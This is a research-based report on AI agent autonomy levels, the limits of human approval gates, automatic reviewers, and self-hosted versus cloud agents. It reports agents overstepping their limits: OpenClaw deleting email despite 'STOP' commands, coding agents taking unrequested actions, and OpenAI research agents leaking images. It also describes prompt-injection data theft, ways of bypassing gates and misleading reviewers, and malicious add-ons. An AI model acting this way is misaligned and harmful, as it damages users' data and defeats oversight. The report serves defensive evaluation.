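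Anthropic has one result that links autonomy to outcomes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More independence clearly didn't prevent better results. But the models, the product and the staff's skill may all have improved over those months, and a few serious failures could still occur despite a higher success rate.

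Most of the agent's turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew substantially: the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Users may not be the main check on the agent, since on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches (35 per cent of stops), while requests for approval or confirmation accounted for 11 per cent.

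Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is mainly about how people with different levels of expertise direct the agent, and is not a study of harm.

### Tests that change only the autonomy

A controlled test would avoid most of these problems. The tester would keep one agent's model, tools and tasks the same, change only how much the agent involves its user, and measure the harm to the user. Published experiments come close, but each either changes something else too or measures something other than harm to the user.

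*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with three versions of an agent that wrote messages on a participant's behalf. The first needed approval for every message. The second sent everything itself while the participant watched. The third sent most messages but held back any in which it detected potentially sensitive information. The design isolates autonomy well, and the third version resembles many real agents, which need approval for only some actions. But the experiment measured participants' trust and privacy concerns. These may not match whether an agent leaks private information, so the results don't show whether more autonomy means more risk.

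*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) separates the user's involvement in planning from their involvement in carrying out the plan. Participants used a daily assistant in one of four arrangements, with or without the chance to edit its plan and with or without the chance to correct its work at each step. This design can show which kind of involvement makes a difference, which a single autonomy level cannot show. The study measures trust and how well the person and the assistant perform together, so a serious error would count only as part of poor performance.

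*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to reach. The model gets identical prompts and safety policies for a set of fund-transfer tasks in two conditions, which differ only in whether it has tools it can actually run. Any increase in rule-breaking when the tools are present must therefore come from the tools. The design doesn't test the effect of approvals, but a tester could adapt it by keeping the tools in place and switching the approval gate on and off.

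Tests of coding agents provide evidence about harm, or something close to it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) presents a test of whether agents do more than their user asked on harmless tasks that they could complete within their instructions. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers ran four products with six models, about 7,500 times in total. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which have permissive designs, took unrequested actions at substantially higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

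That fits the idea that autonomy adds risk, but the products differ in more than their requests for permission. The wording of the task also had a large effect. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. The product stayed the same, so its design could not have caused the increase. An unrequested action also isn't necessarily harmful, since the term covers deleting an old log file as well as deleting the only copy of a thesis.

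Sherwood News reported that Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, made mistakes that could hurt a user in 13 of 100 sample tasks during early tests, such as emailing the wrong person and setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI said that its safeguards cut the error rate by about 90 per cent, which would leave one or two such mistakes in 100 tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among those safeguards, along with refusals of high-risk tasks and active monitoring. The prompts reduce Operator's autonomy, but a refusal removes the task altogether, so lower autonomy can't account for the whole reduction in errors.

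In the closest test so far, a coding agent did the same tasks with and without an approval step. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found harm in 19.7 per cent of tasks without approval and in 6.7 to 18.8 per cent with it, depending on which system did the approving. The approvers were software rather than the agent's user, so the test shows that a check before the action can reduce harm, but not how much a person would catch.

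To test H properly, a rater could copy its user's laptop, run the same 200 tasks with the gates on and off, and restore the copy after each run. The rater would need to run each task several times, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Some tasks would have to be designed to lead H into a serious mistake, because otherwise both versions might cause no losses. A person would answer the approval requests without knowing which tasks these were. The difference in losses between the two sets of runs would measure the effect of H's autonomy on the 200 tasks, but not on other tasks its user might give it.

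### The expected loss from H and C

Without such a test, a user can still make a rough estimate in money. The expected loss is the average amount that harmful actions would cost over many similar weeks:

Expected weekly loss = actions × share that are harmful × share of those that get past review × loss from each

These figures are invented. H and C each take 100 actions a week, and 1 per cent of them are harmful, so each agent attempts an average of one harmful action a week. A harmful action by H costs $200 if it takes effect, because H can damage files and correspondence, but H's user reviews its actions and stops 70 per cent of the harmful ones. A harmful action by C, such as buying an unwanted kettle, costs $30, and nobody reviews C's actions before they take effect.

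| | H with review | H without review | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted each week | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share that get past review | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss from each | $200 | $200 | $30 |
| Expected weekly loss | $60 | $200 | $30 |

Switching off the approvals raises H's expected loss from $60 to $200 a week, with the same model and tools. More autonomy therefore makes H riskier, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. Yet C is rated L5, above H's L4 with approvals on, and has half the expected loss, $30 a week. If C's user could also check its orders and stop the same 70 per cent of harmful ones, C's loss would fall to $9.

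The 70 per cent applies to all of H's harmful actions, including those that H never submits for approval. If 80 per cent of the harmful actions were emails and deletions, the user would have to catch seven in every eight of those emails and deletions to stop 70 per cent overall. The user would have no chance to stop the other 20 per cent, such as overwriting a spreadsheet.

The user could reduce H's expected loss to $30 a week, the same as C's, by stopping 85 per cent of harmful actions instead of 70, or by keeping H away from valuable files so that a typical mistake cost $100 instead of $200. Only the first change depends on the user's attention. A better model would also help. H would have to cut its share of harmful actions from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent to be no riskier without review than it is now with review.

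Which agent is riskier depends on these inputs. C would be riskier if each of its harmful actions cost more than $60, which could easily happen if it bought laptops instead of kettles. The number of actions may also change. Without approvals to wait for, H might take 300 actions a week, and its expected loss would then be $600.

An average can also hide a rare disaster. H's $200 could mean that every harmful action costs $200, or that 99 in 100 cost $100 and the last costs $10,100. The expected loss is the same, but someone with $5,000 in savings could absorb a $200 loss and not a $10,100 one. Before comparing averages, that user should decide the largest loss they could bear and rule out any agent whose reach allows a larger one, whatever its autonomy level.

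## Check whether human approval reduces the harm

H's expected loss of $60 a week assumes that its user stops 70 per cent of its harmful actions, but real users may stop fewer. Approval protects the user only if the agent stops to ask and the user refuses the bad requests. Most scales give an agent a lower level if a person has to approve its actions, so a buyer may take a low level as a sign of protection even when these conditions aren't met.

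### A request to confirm is not a gate

A user can ask an agent in the prompt to confirm its actions, but the model may misread the request, give it too little weight or lose it. A gate in the controlling software blocks the action until a person approves it, whatever the model writes.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, relied on a written request to make OpenClaw, an open-source agent, wait for her approval. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog. She had told the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can still process it, and the condensed version omitted her instruction.

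Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash old mail while she typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* reports that hundreds of emails vanished.

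A rater who had watched the agent work on the test inbox would have recorded that it waits for approval. The agent did wait during the test, but nothing in the software guaranteed that it would.

OpenClaw can ask for the user's approval before running a command, but this is off by default. OpenClaw's security documentation describes this as a deliberate choice for machines with one trusted user. *Exec approvals* lists three settings: never ask, ask if a command isn't on an approved list, and always ask. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, each approval applies to an exact command, the folder it runs in and the contents of the files it uses. If any of these changes after the user approves, the software refuses to run the command. By default, it also refuses if it can't reach a screen to ask the user.

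An agent may still be able to get around an enforced gate. OpenClaw's tool policy filters tools by name, so blocking the "write" tool doesn't prevent the agent from changing files through the command line.

### How often people catch a bad action

Companies often publish the share of requests that users approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent for Claude Code's permission prompts, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 per cent. These rates suggest, but don't prove, that people approve without reading. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will also approve 97 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to say no, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

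A better measure is the share of bad requests that people refuse. To measure this, researchers have to plant bad requests. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with an automatic reviewer that it offers.

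In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Not all seven were clearly harmful. One was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed it.

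*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs of approval prompt, from a short description of the action to a display that linked it to the agent's earlier steps. Each design was tested on 20 volunteers, who each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Test | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
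| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People caught the fewest bad requests in the test where bad requests were rarest. The tests differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. In the worked example, only one in 100 of H's actions is harmful, so H's user is more like Anthropic's testers than like the other volunteers.

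### Too many requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Asking for approval more often can make each request less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards, one that asks a reviewer five times and one that asks hundreds of times. By the 300th routine request, the second guard's reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too, even though that guard seems safer. The paper treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that the guard has to use well.

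Users are also in a poor position to inspect an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that they have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy and safety. People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

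Some users turn approvals off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Anthropic's study of real use found that automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. A rating based on the default settings would have overstated how well those users were protected.

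### Too little information or time

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which can look harmless by itself. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's rule.

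Participants who saw only a short description refused 45.0 per cent of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 56.7 per cent, and adding the user's original rule and a full log raised it to 67.5 per cent. A fourth design contained the same facts as the log but connected the earlier steps to the current request, and participants who saw it refused 75.8 per cent. This last improvement is uncertain because each group had only 20 people, and the fourth design did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

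Participants approved fewer legitimate requests when they had better information, 85.8 per cent with the linked evidence compared with 91.7 per cent with the short description. They also took longer to decide, with the median rising from 16.3 seconds to 33.2. At that pace, approving all 100 of H's weekly actions would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. The participants who approved every action in Yan's test spent an average of about eight seconds on each.

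Sometimes an agent acts faster than its user can respond, as Yue's did. On sensitive sites such as email, OpenAI's Operator has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise actively. This gives the user a better chance of stopping a mistake but removes much of the convenience of delegating the job.

### Harm from reading

Many approval gates cover only actions that change something, but an agent can also do harm by reading. H asks only before sending or deleting, so it can open every bank statement in its user's mailbox without asking. If it reads a page containing a prompt injection, the hidden instructions reach the model before any gate applies.

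Asking users for approval before the agent reads private data only partly protects them. In Yan's test, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant read recent bank transactions, and 12 let it read private messages, though neither was part of the assigned task. Refusing the agent's next request can't undo a disclosure, so blocking the agent's access to sensitive files may protect users better.

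### Ways to ask less often

An allowlist names actions that an agent can take without asking, such as formatting code. This lets users save their attention for less routine requests, but a broad entry can also let through actions they should review. Anthropic found that 43 per cent of Claude Code's active command-line users had rules allowing it to run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action.

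Yan tested a version for ordinary users, in which 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the design blocked only 97 of 245 such actions, or 39.6 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent when people were asked to approve every action. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions without relying on anyone's attention, but participants rarely chose them.

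OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work freely inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, but it needs approval to go outside. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for network access, under which the company allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. These limits hold even when the user is tired, but they don't prevent damage within them. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than expected without leaving the workspace they were given.

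An automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that judges an action before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a dangerous action. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides instead. File reads and edits within the project skip this reviewer, though another check scans what the agent reads for prompt injection. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026.

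### What the figures for automatic reviewers measure

Testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

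Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. People chose their own modes and tasks, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI's results are similar. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, the sandbox contained 9,280 and the reviewer checked the other 720. It denied seven, and only three of those denials led the agent to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer and that it doesn't guarantee security.

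*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), published by the makers of the code editor Cursor, reports that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. These are the company's own figures, and they do not measure how much harm the reviewer prevents. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the figures don't show how many dangerous ones the reviewer allowed.

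Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did much worse in a harder test, missing 81 per cent of dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many got through as file edits, which the reviewer doesn't check. The account is second-hand and the test was designed to be difficult, so 81 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use. But it is a reason not to apply the 89 per cent to every kind of work.

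Automatic review is also less useful if it returns difficult decisions to an inattentive user. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them.

### H's expected loss with weaker review

If review stops only 20 per cent of H's harmful actions, H's expected loss falls from $200 a week to $160. Review would have to stop 85 per cent of them to bring the loss down to C's $30.

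Even a careful user may not manage that with H's present gates. If 80 per cent of H's harmful actions are emails and deletions, as before, the user can't stop the other 20 per cent, because those actions don't need approval. For the actions that do, the table uses the refusal rates from the experiments.

| Share of harmful requests refused | Share of all harmful actions stopped | Expected weekly loss |
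|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 11% | $178 |
| 45.0% (short description) | 36% | $128 |
| 75.8% (linked evidence) | 61% | $79 |
| 100% | 80% | $40 |

The experiments used different people and tasks, so these rows give a range of possible losses for H, not a prediction. The last row doesn't depend on the experiments. Even a user who never missed a bad request would lose more with H than with C, unless H also asked before overwriting files and installing programs, or could reach less valuable data.

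An automatic reviewer that checked every action and stopped 89 per cent of the harmful ones would reduce H's loss to $22. One that stopped 83 per cent would leave it at $34. If the first reviewer replaced both of H's gates, the user would have fewer decisions to make, so H would be more autonomous and might move from L4 to L5 even though its expected loss fell.

### Checks before giving credit for approval

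A rater can record an approval step in the autonomy level as soon as they know that it exists and that software enforces it. To count it as protection, they need to check more:

1. Tell the agent to delete a test file without asking. If it does, the approval was only a request in the prompt and deserves no credit.
2. Try to get the same result another way, such as through the command line. Note which actions have no gate, including reading private data.
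3. Read the prompt as the user will see it. It should show the exact action, the recipient and the content, and where the content came from if that matters.
4. Count the requests in an ordinary day's work. Check how easily the user can choose "always allow", and what that choice covers.
5. Leave a request unanswered to see whether the agent waits, gives up or goes ahead. Then try to stop it partway through a task from each device the user will have to hand.
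6. Plant some harmful requests among many routine ones in a safe copy of the user's accounts. Record how many harmful requests people refuse and how many good ones they reject. Without such a test, calculate the expected loss for a low and a high refusal rate.
7. If an automatic reviewer makes the decisions, look for the share of harmful actions it misses, preferably in tests that its maker didn't design. Record it separately from approval by the user.

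## Compare self-hosted and cloud-hosted agents

An approval gate works the same way on a laptop as on a provider's server. But if a harmful action gets through, the consequences depend partly on where the agent runs, which an autonomy level doesn't show.

According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), self-hosting changes the kind of privacy risk instead of removing it. The user may depend less on how one company handles data, but a single machine holds the agent's memory, passwords and permissions. How safe these are depends largely on the user's choices, such as which add-ons to install.

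### From request to action in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, is the main example of a self-hosted agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025. Its central program, the gateway, runs continuously on a machine the user manages. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), based on the code as of February 2026, and the independent guide *What is OpenClaw?* describe how it handles a request:

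1. The user sends a message from an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.
2. The gateway receives the message and adds the chat history, the list of permitted tools and the agent's skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and programs.
3. The gateway sends all of this to an AI model.
4. If the model replies with a tool call, the software carries it out on the user's machine, for example by running a program.
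5. The gateway sends the answer back to the messaging app.

OpenClaw's default model in May 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), so step 3 sent the text to a company's servers. Users can choose another company's model or run one on their own machine. Whichever model they use, OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in files on the user's disk.

According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, one folder on the disk also holds the settings, the tokens that log the agent in to messaging apps and AI models, and the transcripts of its conversations. The transcripts can include passwords the user pasted and the contents of files the agent read. The software automatically redacts logs and transcripts, but any program or person with access to the disk can still read them, so the documentation advises users to lock the folder.

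### From request to action in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a cloud-hosted agent, in July 2025. The user types a request into ChatGPT, and OpenAI's servers run the controlling software, the model and a remote computer with a browser, where the agent opens web pages. If a site needs a password, the user can take over the remote browser, log in and hand control back, which leaves the browser logged in to that site. A user can also connect a mailbox to ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI's software a token for reading the mail without the password. The agent returns its result to the chat, and OpenAI stores the conversation.

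| | OpenClaw | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling software | User's machine | OpenAI's servers |
| AI model | A provider's servers by default | OpenAI's servers |
| Files it works on | User's disk | Remote computer, uploads and connected accounts |
| Passwords and tokens | User's disk | Remote browser and OpenAI's servers |
| Transcripts and logs | User's disk | OpenAI's servers |

An OpenClaw user can open the folder and see which tokens are in it, while a ChatGPT user has to rely on OpenAI's account of what it stores and for how long, because users can't inspect the company's servers.

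### Mixed designs

By default, OpenClaw combines self-hosting and cloud hosting, because a local program calls a cloud model. If H worked this way and summarised a bank statement, the file would stay on the laptop but its text would go to the model's provider. A local model would avoid that, though H would still send data out whenever it emailed someone or opened a website.

Some people run OpenClaw on a rented server. They manage the software, so the agent is still self-hosted, but it can't overwrite files on a laptop it has no connection to. However, they have to secure a computer that is always online.

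A desktop agent can also run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk. If H ran in one that shared a single folder with the laptop, a bad command could ruin that folder but should not affect the rest of the laptop. H's mailbox would be no safer, because H would still need access to it.

OpenClaw has a sandbox that confines the agent in a similar way. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register. NVIDIA's NemoClaw adds a sandbox around OpenClaw and limits where the agent can send data.

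H would be L4 in all these arrangements.

### Damaged files and stolen credentials

A self-hosted agent with access to the command line can overwrite or delete almost any file its user can. C can't do this, because its browser is on another computer. But a self-hosted agent's mistakes can spread beyond the laptop, as happened with Yue's online inbox, and a cloud agent can damage documents if its user connects an online drive. An online drive may keep earlier versions of a file, but a laptop does so only if its owner has set up backups.

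Stolen credentials can be worse than a damaged file, because the thief can keep using them. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* criticises OpenClaw for storing every API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in one unencrypted file that every skill could read. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Steinberger has since changed OpenClaw so that credentials are less likely to appear in prompts and transcripts, but ClawBeat reports that version 2.0 still doesn't encrypt the secrets it stores on disk.

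Attackers can steal data from a cloud agent through its connections to other services. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's deep research agent leak Gmail data without any action by the user. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) records that OpenAI patched the flaw after Radware reported it. Varonis, another security company, found a flaw in Microsoft Copilot in 2026 that allowed one-click data theft from Gmail, Calendar and Drive, according to its sponsored item in the newsletter tl;dr sec.

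An agent can leak data just by opening a web page. In an example from OpenAI, hidden instructions tell the agent to load an address on the attacker's site with private information added to the end. The attacker reads the information in the site's logs. The user may see nothing, because the agent can load the address in the background, for instance as an image. Requiring approval for outgoing email wouldn't stop this. A self-hosted agent with a browser can leak data the same way.

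Information can also leave a self-hosted agent through messages. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that an agent with the message tool can, by default, send messages from one conversation or app to another. Information from a private WhatsApp chat could therefore end up in a work Slack channel unless the user restricts the tool.

### Control pages exposed to the internet

OpenClaw's owner can manage the gateway through a web page. In an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine unless the owner changes the settings to expose the page. When installed from one of OpenClaw's container images, the gateway accepts outside connections by default, and according to the documentation, users should protect it with a login.

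Security companies search the internet for these pages. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a February count by SecurityScorecard, which later found many more. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives SecurityScorecard's peak figure and a new count from Censys data.

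| Date in 2026 | Source of the data | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| Early count, February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| Peak, February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

The scans don't establish a trend in exposure. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent after February, but it compares scans by two different companies. The March count from Censys data was nearly three times the January count, but the two counts were made with different search terms. About half of the installations in the March count were on servers run by Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, so many of them probably weren't on personal laptops.

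Most of the exposed pages Censys found in January required a token. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln checked a few dozen by hand and found eight with no protection, according to Xakep. On one server, anyone could see the code for linking a new phone to the owner's account on Signal, a private messaging app.

Keeping the page off the internet didn't always prevent attacks. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let a malicious web page steal the gateway's token through the user's browser. The attacker could then turn off the safety controls and run any command. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but the university knew of no confirmed widespread use. An attacker who disabled the approval gates would turn an L4 agent into an L5 one, so the agent's rating could become wrong without the user's knowledge.

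A second flaw, ClawJacked, let a website guess the gateway's password by rapidly trying many possibilities. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* reports that the developers fixed it within 24 hours of learning about it.

A cloud agent's user has no gateway to misconfigure. An attacker has to get into the user's account, plant instructions where the agent will read them, or find a flaw in the provider's systems.

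### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can download skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Researchers found 341 malicious skills there in early 2026, and according to Auth0 the number had passed 800 by February, roughly a fifth of the registry. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes skills disguised as trading bots and financial assistants, with detailed instructions that made them look legitimate. The instructions included installing a program called "AuthTool", which stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and credentials for cloud services.

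Victims ran that program themselves, so requiring approval for the agent's actions would not have stopped it. They would have been exposed to the same theft with a cautious L1 agent as with an unsupervised L5 agent.

Other counts cover skills that are unsafe but not necessarily malicious, since a flaw can be the author's mistake. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26 per cent of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. Automated checks also flag harmless skills. On the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger reports that his team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, about 460 of them appeals over skills wrongly marked as suspicious.

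Cloud agents have add-ons too, such as connections to other companies' services. A malicious add-on could misuse whatever the user shared with it, but it would normally run on a server, away from the passwords on the user's laptop. C has no add-ons, so its user doesn't face this risk.

### Missed updates

A patch protects a self-hosted agent only once its user installs it. OpenClaw's developers fixed two serious flaws in the last week of January 2026. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that a SecurityScorecard scan in February still found 12,812 installations that attackers could take over completely. Even users who update quickly may not be protected, because patches can be incomplete, as researchers soon found with the one for CVE-2026-25253, according to SecurityWeek.

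A cloud provider can fix a flaw for everyone at once, which helps people who neglect updates. But its users can't fix the flaw themselves if the provider is slow or disagrees that there is a problem. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how its researcher told OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through web addresses. He found little interest in fixing it, while Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat that May. The security company PromptArmor later reported a way to steal data through the page where developers view OpenAI's logs. The reporting service closed the case as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups.

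Open-source users have more options in that situation. They can switch off the affected feature, change the code or move to another version, though most people without programming experience would probably have to wait for the developers.

### Data held by the provider

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users and posted them on outside image-hosting sites. OpenAI acknowledged that this was "not an appropriate use of this data" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). The links weren't publicly listed. OpenAI had worked with the hosts to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

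Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that the images were posted by agents in OpenAI's research environment, not by the users' own agents. The images came from accounts that let OpenAI train models on their data. OpenAI removes account details before training and said it couldn't link the images back to users. It declined to say whether they showed real people or when the agents posted them, but said the leak predated the safeguards it added after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

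The autonomy of the user's agent made no difference here. Someone who only asked ChatGPT to describe a photo, which is L1 use, could have had an image among the 53. The relevant setting was "Improve the model for everyone", which lets ChatGPT users choose whether OpenAI trains on their data. OpenAI excludes data from business and API accounts unless an administrator opts in, so the data of an OpenClaw user who called OpenAI's models through the API would usually have been excluded.

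In November 2025, an attacker stole data about OpenAI API users from Mixpanel, a company that provided analytics for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* attributes the theft to fraudulent text messages that tricked employees. OpenAI said the data might include names, email addresses and approximate locations. No passwords, chats or API keys leaked. Someone who ran OpenClaw on their own laptop could still have been affected through the OpenAI account they used for the model.

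A breach at a provider can affect many people at once, and careful customers can't prevent it. Self-hosting avoids storing everyone's files in one place, but a flaw in shared software can still give attackers access to thousands of separate machines.

### Changes made without consent

OpenClaw blocks the model from changing certain settings, but its developers kept the list of protected settings by hand and did not add every new setting that needed protection. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a prompt injection could therefore make the model save unsafe changes, including to how the agent ran commands and where it sent credentials. The attack worked only if the model had access to a tool reserved for the owner, but the changes would remain after the task ended.

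Other people can also direct the agent. OpenClaw's trust model assumes one trusted operator per gateway. If H's user let relatives message H in a family group chat, any of them could ask it to open the user's files. The software would be working as designed, because it treats permission to message the agent as permission to use its tools.

When a cloud provider changes its agent, the user usually can't keep the old version. OpenClaw users can postpone an update they don't want, but doing so leaves known flaws unfixed.

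### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

H's user can close the program or switch off the laptop without anyone else's cooperation. This requires access to the laptop, which Yue lacked when she tried to stop her agent by phone. After stopping the agent, the user alone is responsible for restoring the files from a backup, replacing every password the agent could reach and working out what happened. OpenClaw's documentation includes a guide to these tasks.

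C's user depends on the provider's stop button. Closing the laptop may not stop C, because it runs elsewhere. But a provider can shut down a faulty agent for all its customers, and it may have logs and staff to investigate. It can also do things an individual would find difficult, such as persuading several hosting companies to take down images.

Withdrawing an agent's permissions may not stop a task that has already started. The security company Trail of Bits found problems with how OpenClaw enforced permissions during long tasks, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's post about the audit. One lesson from the audit was that software should recheck permissions while a task runs, so that revoking access takes effect immediately. A user of either kind of agent can test this by revoking its permissions during a harmless task.

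### Why counts of flaws can't rank the two

OpenClaw's long public list of flaws doesn't mean it is more dangerous than cloud agents, none of which has a comparable list. Steinberger says OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. His team published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 submitted as critical, it closed 95.

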